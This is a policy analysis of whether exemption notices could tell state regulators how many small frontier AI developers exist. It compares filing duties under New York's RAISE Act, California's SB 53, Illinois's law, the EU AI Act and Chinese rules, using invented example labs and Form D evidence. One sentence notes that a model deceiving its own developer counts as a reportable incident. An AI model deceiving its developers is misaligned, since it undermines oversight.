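# Registering exempt AI developers: can filings tell regulators how many there are?

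## Who exempt AI developers are and why regulators may not know of them

An exempt AI developer is an organisation that an AI law releases from some or all of the law's duties because of the organisation's size, the purpose of its work or the type of AI system it builds. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act both exempt developers in this way. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in its final form on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws place their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and require much less, or nothing, of everyone else.

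The exemptions spare small companies paperwork, but a state may not know how many of these companies there are, because they file nothing that would identify them. Regulators in finance, tax and several other fields address this by asking exempt parties for a short periodic notice. Whether similar notices would give AI regulators an accurate count of the developers building the most powerful models depends first on whom the laws cover.

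### Frontier models and the people who train them

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the Californian statute in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation, defines its terms almost word for word as the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) does. The New York bill gave the RAISE Act its present text. Both define a foundation model as a general-purpose system, such as the language models behind chatbots, that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 (a hundred million billion billion) computing operations. The total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material change that the developer applies afterwards. A lab that uses 8 × 10^25 operations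 to train a base model and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has therefore trained a frontier model, though neither stage exceeds the threshold alone.

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model, or who has begun training a model and intends to use enough computing power to make it one. Developers therefore gain this status when training begins, which can be long before outsiders hear of the model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that the definition excludes companies that only use, host or build applications on other people's models. It is less clear whether the definition covers a company that downloads someone else's frontier model and fine-tunes it. The definition refers to the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use", which suggests that a few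 days of fine-tuning would not be enough. But the rule for adding up the total includes the original training run and doesn't specify who must have carried it out. The number of frontier developers could differ considerably between the two readings.

A large frontier developer is a frontier developer whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a small subsidiary counts as large if its group's combined revenue is above $500 million. Investment does not count as revenue, so a start-up that raises $2 billion, spends it on chips and sells nothing stays below the threshold. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a company whose 2027 sales pass $500 million in March of that year becomes large only in January 2028. New York's legislature originally defined "large" by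 computing power, then switched to California's revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes this change as narrowing the class. A lab with enormous training runs but little revenue can now fall into the lighter tier in both states.

Three invented companies illustrate which duties apply to which developers. Halvorsen AI trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and took in $4 billion last year, so all the duties apply to it. It must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or to a billion dollars of damage, in one incident. It must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models, normally every three months. In New York,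 it must also register.

Wexcombe Labs trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and took in $60 million. It is a frontier developer but not a large one, so only some of the duties apply to it. When it releases a model, it must post a short transparency report on its website with a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions. It must report critical safety incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, and it must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. In California it also may not silence or punish safety staff who report serious dangers. But in both laws, the fines for missing documents and unreported incidents apply only to large frontier developers, so it is unclear what fine, if any, Wexcombe would face for skipping its report.

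Brackenfield trained a model for drafting contracts with 5 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth of the threshold. It has no obligations under either law, and would have none even if it earned a billion dollars a year, because the revenue test applies only to companies that have exceeded the computing threshold. New York's RAISE Act also does not apply, at any scale, to the Empire AI research consortium, or to accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. California's law has no such exception.

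Of the three, Wexcombe is the developer regulators should worry most about not knowing of, because it has the kind of model the laws are about. It became a frontier developer the day it started training, without filing a form. It could then use the model in-house for a year without filing anything. It could also let outside testers try the model, since both laws exclude access given mainly for development or evaluation from the meaning of "deploy". When it starts selling access, it posts a transparency report on its own website but need not send the state a copy. An official could find the report with a web search, but only after hearing of Wexcombe. Wexcombe must send the state incident reports, but only serious events count as incidents, for instance the theft of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) that leads to injury or death, or a model deceiving its own developer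 in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Wexcombe may go for years without an incident to report.

### Licences, registrations and notices

A state has several ways of learning about Wexcombe, and they differ in how much they demand of it.

Under a licensing system, Wexcombe could not operate until an agency had approved it, and the agency could later withdraw its approval. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, describe licensing as a way of deciding who may engage in an activity at all, and they advise against building it into an early AI register because safety evaluations and standards are still immature. Registration would only require Wexcombe to give its name and particulars, and the agency would not decide whether it should be allowed to operate. But where a law forbids anyone to operate unregistered and lets the agency strike names off, registration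 resembles a licence that the agency grants on request.

An exemption notice is a filing in which an exempt party tells the regulator that it exists and which exemption it relies on. In its notice, Wexcombe would state that it has trained a frontier model, that its group revenue last year was below $500 million, and that it therefore claims exemption from the duties of a large developer. The form may look much like a registration form, but the filer is claiming an exemption rather than taking on duties as a registrant does.

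A self-executing exemption requires no filing and applies whenever the facts fit, even if the party has never read the law. The $500 million threshold works this way in both states today. Wexcombe sees $60 million in its accounts and does nothing further. A developer may well have written down the facts that a notice would contain, however. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide, advises developers to write a memorandum recording their computing assumptions, affiliate revenue, links to New York and any exceptions they rely on. That memorandum stays in the company's files, and an exemption notice would need only a few lines copied from it.

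### Coverage and overcount

Suppose ten companies are in Wexcombe's position and the state requires each to file an exemption notice. Seven do. The register lists nine companies, however, because it still includes one that has closed and one that is now a large developer because its revenue has grown past $500 million.

Coverage is the share of those who should be on the register who are on it, here seven out of ten, or 70%. The overcount is the number of entries for parties that have closed, merged or ceased to qualify, here two. The total on the register combines them:

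names on register = (true number × coverage) + overcount

9 = (10 × 0.7) + 2

The count of nine is close to the actual ten only because three missing companies and two outdated entries nearly cancel out. An official who sees only the total cannot tell this case from very different ones.

| True number of companies | Active companies on the register | Outdated entries | Names on the register | Coverage |
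|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 100% |
| 10 | 7 | 2 | 9 | 70% |
| 20 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 25% |

The overcount is the easier problem, because the agency can write to all nine and see who answers. Low coverage is harder to detect, because a company that never filed has no entry to check. Finding it takes an outside list, meaning a list of the same population that somebody compiled independently of the register. With so few companies, each one that fails to file also lowers coverage by ten percentage points.

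### What the count is for

How much these errors matter depends on what the regulator wants to do with the number.

A register can help regulators notice growth in the number of exempt developers. California's legislature found in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and that more legislation may then be needed, so someone has to notice when that happens. A steady undercount does little harm for this purpose. If the register includes 70% of companies every year, a rise from seven names to fourteen still reflects a doubling. A change in coverage is a bigger problem. In the first years of a new filing duty, more companies will presumably hear of it each year, so the register would grow even if the number of companies did not.

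A regulator also needs to check whether the thresholds still fit. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to recommend changes so that "frontier developer" covers only developers at the frontier and "large frontier developer" only well-resourced ones. The department must also consider how well outsiders can verify which developers meet each definition. For this review, it would want to know at least each exempt developer's rough band of revenue and computing power, because a count alone would not help much. Forty companies with revenue just under $500 million and forty with no sales give the same count, but a reviewer would draw different conclusions from them about where to set the thresholds. The department would also want to know whether the companies that fail to file are concentrated in one band.

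After an incident, officials need names and telephone numbers. If thieves copied one lab's model weights through a flaw in software that many labs use, the state might want to warn the others the same afternoon. New York will have three points of contact for every large developer that has registered. It will have only whatever contact form Wexcombe put on its website, and only if the company has released a model and someone at the agency knows of it. A register that covered 90% of labs would work very well for most statistical purposes, but it would still leave one lab in ten without a warning.

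Budgeting requires a less exact count. New York's office charges its running costs to the large developers in pro rata shares, but it must review critical incident reports from frontier developers of every size. Whether there are ten or fifteen small developers will hardly change how many people it hires, but it would need to know if there were a hundred.

### Early proposals for an AI register

Proposals for an official AI register predate both state laws, though the early ones were for registers of models. In July 2023, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly published *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*. They complained that only the companies building such models knew what they were building, and that even those companies could only guess about their peers. They wanted each country to register large generative models near or slightly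 above GPT-4's level, judged by capabilities and by size, which could be measured in parameters or training compute. Developers would confidentially disclose each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to the government, but would not hand over the model itself. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be unlawful, and a deceptive filing could lead to removal from the register. They treated licensing as a possible later step, but a register with those powers would already be partly a licensing system.

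Only developers of large models would have had to register, whatever the size of the company, so Wexcombe would have been on the list and Brackenfield would not. Hadfield and colleagues also expected registration to separate scrupulous developers from evasive ones, since most of those who registered would mean no harm and those who did not would merit a closer look. That works only if officials have another way to find unregistered developers. The ban on using unregistered models gives them one, because customers can ask for proof of registration, but it does not help them find a lab that keeps its model to itself.

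The research group Convergence Analysis took up the subject in 2024, first with a review of existing rules in the United States, the European Union and China, Convergence Analysis' *AI Model Registries* (2024), and then with the full proposal by McKernon and colleagues, of whom Hadfield was one. Their example criteria would bring in a model that met any one of several tests:

- at least 10^26 operations in training, the figure in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI;
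- at least 10^14 tokens (word fragments) of training data;
- at least 10^12 parameters active while the model runs;
- at least 10^23 operations, if the developer trained the model mainly on data from a high-risk field such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or if the model had proved able to make work in such a field easier.

None of these criteria depends on revenue. The threshold for high-risk fields is a thousand times lower than the general one and could have covered specialist companies much smaller than Wexcombe. McKernon and colleagues noted that only a handful of labs could build frontier models at the time, but thought that start-ups might come under the reporting rules later. They asked regulators not to burden small organisations beyond their capacity, and their main safeguard was to keep the required information to a minimum.

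A register of models would give only a rough count of developers. One company may have many models, which is partly why McKernon and colleagues proposed grouping entries into families. By their account, the name GPT-3 alone had come to cover at least fifty models. They would also require registration only before public deployment, so a company that was still training its model or using it only in-house would not appear.

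By 2025 part of the debate had moved from models to companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argued that frontier AI statutes should cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses. SB 53 and the RAISE Act combine the two approaches. They define a frontier developer by the computing power used to train its model, and a large frontier developer by its revenue as well. Under either of the early proposals, Wexcombe would have had to register its model before selling access to it. New York's register covers only large frontier developers, so it will not include Wexcombe.

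## Filing duties in current AI laws and whom they leave out

None of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois requires a small frontier developer to tell the state that it exists. New York and Illinois will register large developers from January 2027, while California has no register of developers. Small developers in all three states have other duties that could bring them to officials' attention, but only after certain events.

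### New York's register

New York's registration duty is in section 1428 of its General Business Law, *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026). From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model wholly or partly in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the supervising office's costs. Development alone triggers the duty, so Halvorsen, the invented company with $4 billion in revenue, must file before it trains a frontier model in the state, even if it never intends to sell access. Wexcombe, with a similar model and $60 million in revenue, does not have to file.

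The statement must give the developer's identity and every name it does business under, its principal address and the address of each office in New York, its main owners, and three points of contact. If Halvorsen or its ultimate parent is privately held, it must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did at any time in the previous five years. If Halvorsen or its parent is publicly traded, it must list only owners of 50% or more, which means many public companies will have nobody to name.

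These items do not include revenue, computing power or model names, though the office can require more information in the statement. Unless it does, the register will identify the large developers and their owners but will not show how far the developers exceed the thresholds.

A developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the frontier model or the reported information changes materially. If it fails to file, or leaves false information uncorrected, the office may fine it $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, and may also collect any unpaid assessments. A full year without filing would cost $365,000, which is less than 0.01% of Halvorsen's revenue. Under the full act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one if a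 large developer fails to transmit a required document. A disclosure statement appears to be such a document, and section 1428 allows the daily fine on top of other penalties.

Wexcombe is almost certainly not subject to the daily fine, though the fine's wording is odd. It applies to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model", a term that the act never defines and that, read alone, might seem to include Wexcombe's large model. But the fine is for lacking a disclosure "as required by this section", and the section requires one only from large frontier developers.

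The supervising office is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services. It opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and registration is due by 1 January 2027. Infobae (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that will have to register. Neither outlet reported that any company had done so. DIGIT must publish a list of those that file, without their contact details, so outsiders should eventually be able to check which companies have registered.

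The state is still hiring the people who will enforce the duty. In September the local radio station WRFA reported that DIGIT had made its first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, deputy director for the RAISE Act. Staff from elsewhere in the department were already working on the law, and the governor's office expected more hires in the following weeks and months. On 17 November the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a separate unit to enforce the act and other AI safety laws, which was also still recruiting. The Paypers (2026) reported that a state spokesperson declined to explain how New York would proceed against companies that fail to register.

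The Paypers, a trade publication on payments, also reported that the law applies to large frontier developers, defined as companies with more than $500 million in revenue. This description omits the computing threshold and the duties of smaller developers. If Wexcombe's managers relied on that article, they would conclude that they had no duties to the state, not even to report a serious incident.

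### What a missing name means

An official cannot tell from New York's list why a company is missing from it. Suppose the list has six names in February 2027, and the official hears about a seventh company that trains very large models. The company might be a small frontier developer with no duty to register, or a large one that is breaking the law. Its models might have been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Or it might have no connection with New York, since the act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

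The same problem arises when an exempt company grows. Suppose Wexcombe's revenue reaches $520 million in 2027. It becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028 and must register if it is still developing or running its model in New York. If it doesn't register, the public list will stay the same. If Wexcombe had filed an exemption notice with a rough revenue figure the year before, the office could have written to it in January to ask for its latest accounts.

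New York's geographical limit also means that a register would miss some labs during training and internal use, even if every developer with a connection to the state filed. National Law Review (2026) notes that the location of a company's headquarters does not settle whether the act applies. A Californian lab that sells access to New Yorkers is probably covered, because its model operates partly in the state. But a lab that trains its model in Texas and uses it only in San Francisco is probably not covered, and it may have no connection with New York until it releases the model.

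### Illinois's version

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as the California and New York laws. Developers must file an ownership disclosure statement with the state's emergency management and homeland security agency (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). They must renew it every year, twice as often as in New York, and whenever the information materially changes. They must also pay a fee.

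The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the text the governor signed, put this duty only on large frontier developers. Its wording closely follows New York's. Under that version, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois from 1 January 2027 without a current statement on file.

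Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. A company that crosses the revenue line during 2028 becomes large on 1 January 2029, so its audit duty begins around the start of April. To enforce the duty from that date, the agency must know that the company has crossed the line, which it will if the company promptly files its disclosure statement. If the company files nothing, the agency has no earlier record of it as a small developer that might have grown.

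### What small frontier developers still owe

The transparency report is the main routine duty of small frontier developers in California, New York and Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the Illinois bill lists transparency and incident reports among the duties of large developers, but the engrossed bill requires both from every frontier developer, as California and New York do.

Under Illinois's engrossed bill, as in the other two states, a small developer posts the report on its own website and does not have to send the state a copy. The report can be part of a longer document, such as the model card that many labs publish with a new model. The report does not have to give the computing power that went into the model or the developer's revenue in any of the three states, although those two facts determine the developer's tier.

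This makes it hard to count developers from California's first year of reports. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, so any small developer that released a new frontier model during the year should have published a report. To find those developers, a researcher would have to collect model cards from across the industry, estimate each model's training computation, and work out the combined revenue of the developer's corporate group, though many of the companies are private and publish no accounts. California keeps no public list showing whether any developer with revenue below $500 million published a report in 2026.

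Small developers must file incident reports with the state. In Illinois, a developer must report to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The reporting forms in all three states must cover the date, why the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. If Wexcombe had kept its model entirely in-house, an incident could therefore be the first event that required it to contact the state. The official would then know that Wexcombe exists, but not necessarily how large it is.

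California and Illinois also encourage developers to report incidents involving foundation models below the frontier threshold. Brackenfield, whose contract-drafting model used a twentieth of the threshold amount, could file such a report but doesn't have to. Members of the public can report incidents in all three states. Safety staff can also take concerns to the attorney general in California or call a state hotline in Illinois, but New York's act has no whistleblower provisions. These channels may give officials useful leads, but they depend on somebody seeing a problem, so a small developer where nothing goes wrong will generate no reports.

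The annual public reports on incidents will not fill the gap either. California must publish its first by January 2027, New York in January 2028 and Illinois by January 2029. All three states will anonymize and aggregate the information, so only the offices will know which small developers reported an incident.

### Filings triggered by release

A developer must produce a transparency report only when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Internal use and outside testing do not count as deployment. Illinois's engrossed bill also excludes access given mainly for research.

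The wait between training and release causes an undercount even when every company obeys the law. Suppose six small companies a year begin their first frontier training run, and each releases its model fourteen months later. At any moment, about seven companies (6 × 14/12) are frontier developers but have not yet had to publish a report. After three years, eighteen companies have begun frontier training and about eleven have reported.

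Faster growth makes the undercount worse, so a regulator using transparency reports to watch for growth would miss the largest share of companies when the field was growing fastest. Suppose instead that two companies enter in the first year, four in the second and twelve in the third. The total is again eighteen, but only about five have reported because most entered recently.

| Small companies entering in years 1, 2 and 3 | Total after three years | Have published a report | Not yet due to publish |
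|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 6 | 18 | about 11 | about 7 |
| 2, 4, 12 | 18 | about 5 | about 13 |

Companies that never release a model would never be counted. A small trading firm might train a frontier model solely for its own analysts and never owe a transparency report. Legislators evidently thought internal use could be dangerous, because all three states require large developers, but not small ones, to send regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York's current guidance sets a deadline of 30 days after the end of each quarter, according to National Law Review. California should also learn the names of its large developers from these summaries, though it has no formal register.

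An earlier trigger would need little new drafting. Section 1428 already applies to large developers that "develop" a frontier model, and an exemption notice could use the same word for small ones. In New York and California, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as training starts, because the computing power it intends to use counts. Illinois's engrossed bill is less clear because it covers a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model using the required computing power, and does not mention intention. A company that has used 10^25 operations in a run planned to reach 2 × 10^26 is a frontier developer in New York, but it could argue that it is not yet one in Illinois.

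### Two possible routes to an exemption notice

The three laws contain one filing through which a small developer could identify itself to the state without an incident. Each law allows frontier developers to follow a designated federal standard instead of certain state requirements if they declare their intention to the responsible agency. In California and New York, this option covers incident reporting. Illinois's engrossed bill is broader and refers to compliance with the act as a whole, but it accepts only federal standards that also require independent audits of large developers.

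If New York designated a federal standard and Wexcombe chose it, DIGIT would receive a declaration from a company that had never registered. The declaration would work much like an exemption notice, because it would name Wexcombe and the alternative rule the company relied on. But DIGIT could use these declarations to count only the developers that chose the federal standard, and a company that expects no incidents has little reason to choose between two ways of reporting them. A declaration also lasts until the developer revokes it or the agency withdraws the designation, so companies that close could remain on file.

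New York might also create an exemption notice by regulation. Section 1429 of its law lets the office adopt rules to implement the act and consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The section does not expressly limit this power to large developers. A short notice from small developers would give the office a list of companies to contact about their existing duty to report incidents.

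A developer could object that the legislature, by choosing to register large developers, implicitly chose not to register small ones. It could add that the statute's examples of further reporting, such as information after an incident and copies of safety frameworks, concern what developers do rather than whether they exist. The examples are expressly not exhaustive, so the office has a reasonable case, but a new statute would be safer. California would probably need a new statute anyway because, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out, its law does not give the supervising agency the broad rule-making authority that New York's does.

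### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a filing much closer to an exemption notice, although it concerns the uses of AI systems rather than the training of frontier models. The act lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and treats systems built for them as high-risk. Article 6(3) lets a provider conclude that its own system is an exception because it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. For example, the system might perform only a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a person who then makes the decision. The exception does not cover systems that profile individuals.

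Under Article 6(4), a provider claiming the exception must document its assessment before putting the system on the market and show it to national authorities on request. Article 49(2) also requires the provider to register itself and the system in an EU database. For example, a company selling software that removes duplicate job applications would have to give its name and contact details, the system's purpose, the ground for the exception and a short summary of its reasoning. Most of the database is public, but entries on law enforcement, migration and border control go into a restricted section.

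These entries would show a regulator how often companies claim an exception and on what grounds. They would leave out a provider that decides its product is not on the list of sensitive uses, because that provider needs no exception. An American exemption notice would likewise miss a developer that wrongly believed its training run was below 10^26 operations. The number of entries would also exceed the number of companies, since one provider may exempt a dozen systems.

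In November 2025 the European Commission proposed removing the registration duty in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. Providers would still have had to document their assessments, but authorities would have needed to know which providers to ask for them. The 2024 act contains the duty in Articles 6(4) and 49(2), but whether and how it applies now depends on the amendments the EU adopted in 2026.

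The act separately requires notice of powerful general-purpose models. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets that condition or the provider learns that it will, so a company may have to file while still training the model. The duty doesn't depend on revenue, so Wexcombe would have to notify the Commission if it planned to offer its model in the EU. A developer with no such plans generally doesn't have to file.

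A provider can contest the classification in the same filing by arguing that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite the computing power used. If the Commission rejects the argument, the stricter duties apply. The Commission can also designate models itself, including after an alert from its scientific panel, and the provider of a designated model can later ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons. Because a provider must notify the Commission even if it expects to win the argument, the Commission would be able to count the models it released from the stricter duties as well as those it kept under them.

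The public would probably see less. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. A model would not belong on that list if its provider had successfully contested the classification.

### China

China uses a full filing and a lighter registration for generative AI services. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing from providers whose public services could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Provincial offices of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, examine each filing before the national body completes it. A company whose product only calls a model that has already been filed can instead register with the local office, which needs much less information because the model has already been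 examined.

The two tiers show how a regulator can reduce a small company's paperwork while still keeping track of the company. Registered applications must display the name and filing number of the model they use, so customers and app stores can notice when a number is missing. But both tiers count services rather than developers, and one model may support hundreds of applications. The measures also exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a lab that keeps its model in-house has nothing to file under them, much like Wexcombe before release.

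### The US Commerce Department's proposal

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a federal reporting system that would have covered training itself. American companies would have filed quarterly reports if they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to within six months. Operators of very large computing clusters would also have reported. The proposal had no revenue test, so Wexcombe would have had to file as well as Halvorsen. A company that had filed before would have had to confirm in later quarters if it had nothing further to report, which would have helped officials tell an inactive company from one that had stopped complying. The bureau estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. The proposal rested on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and the bureau had not finalized it when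 President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### The filing duties compared

| Law | Who files | Do exempt parties file? | How often | Is the list public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers register | No; small frontier developers report only incidents | Every two years and on material changes | Yes, without contact details |
| California, SB 53 | Large frontier developers send summaries of internal-use risks | No; small frontier developers report only incidents | Normally every three months | No list of developers |
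| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers register | No; small frontier developers report only incidents | Every year and on material changes | Davis Wright Tremaine mention no public list |
| EU AI Act, Articles 6(4) and 49(2), as adopted in 2024 | Providers that judge their own listed systems not to be high-risk | Yes | Once before release, then kept up to date | Mostly |
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Providers of general-purpose models above 10^25 operations | Yes, including those that contest the classification | Once per model, within two weeks | The act requires a list of models with systemic risk |
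| China, full filing | Providers of public generative AI services that could influence opinion or mobilise people | No; services not offered to the public are outside the rules | Before launch | Yes |
| China, lighter registration | Providers of applications built on filed models | Yes, in place of the full filing | Before launch | Yes, through local offices |
| US Commerce Department proposal, never in force | Companies training above 10^26 operations and operators of very large clusters | No exemption for small companies | Every three months | No |

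## What makes an exempt party file

Suppose New York's AI office, DIGIT, required every small frontier developer to file a short exemption notice once a year. Wexcombe, with its frontier model and $60 million in revenue, might not file one even if its managers meant to obey the law. They would have to learn that the rule existed and work out that it applied to them before they could weigh the cost of filing against the penalty for not filing.

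### From hearing of the rule to filing

A company files only if its managers learn of the rule, measure the company against the thresholds, conclude that it is a small frontier developer, and then choose to send the notice. Coverage is the product of the success rates at these steps. If 80% of the companies that should file learn of the rule, 90% of those measure themselves properly, 95% of those reach the right conclusion and 75% of those choose to file, then

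0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.75 = 0.51

and about half the companies are on the register. A penalty acts mainly on the last step. Even if it persuaded every company that got that far, coverage would rise only to 68%.

Ignorance of filing rules is common even among professionals. Haviland (2026), in *Important Dates And Reminders For Investment Advisers*, recalls that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) examined investment advisers under a rule that makes large traders identify themselves on a form. In December 2020, the SEC reported that its staff had found numerous advisers who did not know of the rule or were unfamiliar with its requirements. Those firms are heavily regulated and employ people to follow such rules, so an AI lab with forty engineers and one lawyer could easily do worse.

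It can be hard to measure whether a lab has crossed the computing threshold for a frontier developer. Suppose a lab trains a model for 100 days on 25,000 rented chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. At full speed the run would use about 2.2 × 10^26 operations, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If they average 45% of full speed, the total is 9.7 × 10^25, just below the threshold, but at 50% it is 1.1 × 10^26, which makes the lab a frontier developer. The lab must also add the operations used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which different teams may have carried out on different machines.

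The revenue test includes affiliates, so Wexcombe can't rely only on the $60 million in its own accounts. If an investment fund controls both Wexcombe and a supermarket chain with $900 million in sales, their combined revenue is $960 million and Wexcombe is a large frontier developer. Wexcombe's managers may never have spoken to anyone at the supermarket chain, so they could file an exemption notice in good faith and be wrong.

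A company with an unfinished training run is hard to classify because the definition of a frontier developer depends partly on intention. In New York and California, a company that starts a run planned for 1.2 × 10^26 operations becomes a frontier developer on the first day. If it runs out of money after 3 × 10^25, it has not used the threshold amount and no longer intends to, so it presumably stops being one. If the notice is due 60 days after the start, it is unclear whether the company still owes it. A company can also become a frontier developer partway through a run. If a run planned to end at 8 × 10^25 goes well, managers may decide to extend it past the threshold, and the company becomes a frontier developer when they decide, without outsiders knowing.

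Even after doing the calculations, some companies will be unsure whether they need to file. For instance, a lab that fine-tunes another company's frontier model could reasonably argue either way. A lab that would rather stay off the register will probably find the argument against filing more persuasive. A few cautious labs will file when they don't need to, which adds to the overcount.

### The filing decision

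Consider a company that knows it should file. If its managers think only about money, they will file when

c + v < p × (F + E)

where c is the cost of preparing and sending the notice, v is the cost of being visible, p is the chance that the regulator detects a company that has not filed, F is the fine, and E is the value of the exemption that the company loses by not filing.

For Wexcombe, c might be a few hours of a lawyer's time. Being visible could hurt the company much more. Officials would learn from the notice that Wexcombe has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and so would competitors if the list were public. The notice might lead to questions about the company's incident reporting, or attract thieves who want the model's weights.

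Both states' size exemptions apply automatically, without a filing, so E is currently zero. If the new rule copied New York's $1,000-a-day fine for unregistered large developers, a company that didn't file for a year would owe $365,000. That is 0.073% of $500 million, the highest revenue a company could have and still be exempt, and 0.6% of Wexcombe's revenue. If filing and visibility together cost Wexcombe $50,000, it will file only if it puts the chance of detection above 13.7% ($50,000 ÷ $365,000). If they cost $500,000, it won't file even if detection is certain.

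Suppose a small developer that fails to file also loses its exemption and takes on all the duties of a large one. If those duties would cost Wexcombe $2 million a year, the amount at stake rises from $365,000 to $2,365,000.

| Cost of filing and visibility | Chance of detection needed if only the fine applies | Chance of detection needed if the exemption also depends on filing |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
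| $50,000 | 13.7% | 2.1% |
| $200,000 | 54.8% | 8.5% |
| $500,000 | Never worth filing | 21.1% |

The fine might be much smaller in practice, because New York's office can impose it only after notice and a hearing. If the office counted only the days after its notice, and Wexcombe filed within a month, the fine would be at most $30,000. With costs of $50,000, Wexcombe would do better to wait for a notice than to file without one.

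Making the exemption conditional on filing increases the penalty for not filing, but it doesn't help officials find the companies that don't file. An undetected company keeps the exemption in practice. The condition also makes an honest mistake very expensive. An official who would fine a small lab $5,000 might hesitate to impose $2 million of extra duties on it over a missing form, and labs that expected this hesitation would take the threat less seriously.

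### Companies that skip Form D

American securities law provides a large-scale test of a notice backed by weak penalties. A company that sells shares must register the sale with the SEC or rely on an exemption. Many private companies use Regulation D, a set of SEC rules that lets them raise unlimited sums from wealthy or institutional investors. They must file a Form D, which is free, within 15 days of the first sale. The form gives the names of directors and officers, the industry, the type of securities and the amount raised. Companies may also choose to report their revenue, in broad bands.

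Filing used to be a condition of the exemption. Hanley and Yu recount in *Strategic Regulatory Non-Disclosure* that the SEC raised the idea of dropping the condition in 1988 and did so in 1989, despite substantial opposition from state regulators. The SEC expected the change to save companies money without harming investors. To give companies another reason to file, it added Rule 507, which bars a company from using Regulation D in future if a court has issued an injunction against it for failing to file. This made the loss of the exemption, E, a remote possibility. Companies caught not filing also faced little risk of other penalties. In *SEC Enforcement Actions For Late Form D Filings* (Securities Law Blog, 2025), the lawyer Laura Anthony reports that an SEC staff member once told her the agency would not act against a company for a missing Form D alone.

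Many companies seem to have skipped Form D. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Small Business Regulation D Exemption Process* (2004) compared Form D filings with 18 registration statements, in which companies must disclose their unregistered share sales of the past three years. In 16 of the 18, at least one Regulation D sale appeared to have no Form D. The auditors picked the 18 by judgement from about 320, so the result doesn't estimate the overall rate. They also seem to have checked only about one year of forms against three years of sales, so companies may have filed some of the missing forms earlier. The comparison used only records that the SEC already held, and the auditors suggested that the SEC consider making it a routine check.

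Hanley and Yu matched a much larger sample, about 44,000 rounds of venture capital investment from 2009 to 2019, with the SEC's online database and found no Form D for about 58% of them. About 54% of the companies never filed for any round. Ewens and Malenko, whose work they cite, used another database of venture-backed companies and found that 31.5% never filed. The gap suggests that the result depends heavily on which companies a database includes and how researchers match names.

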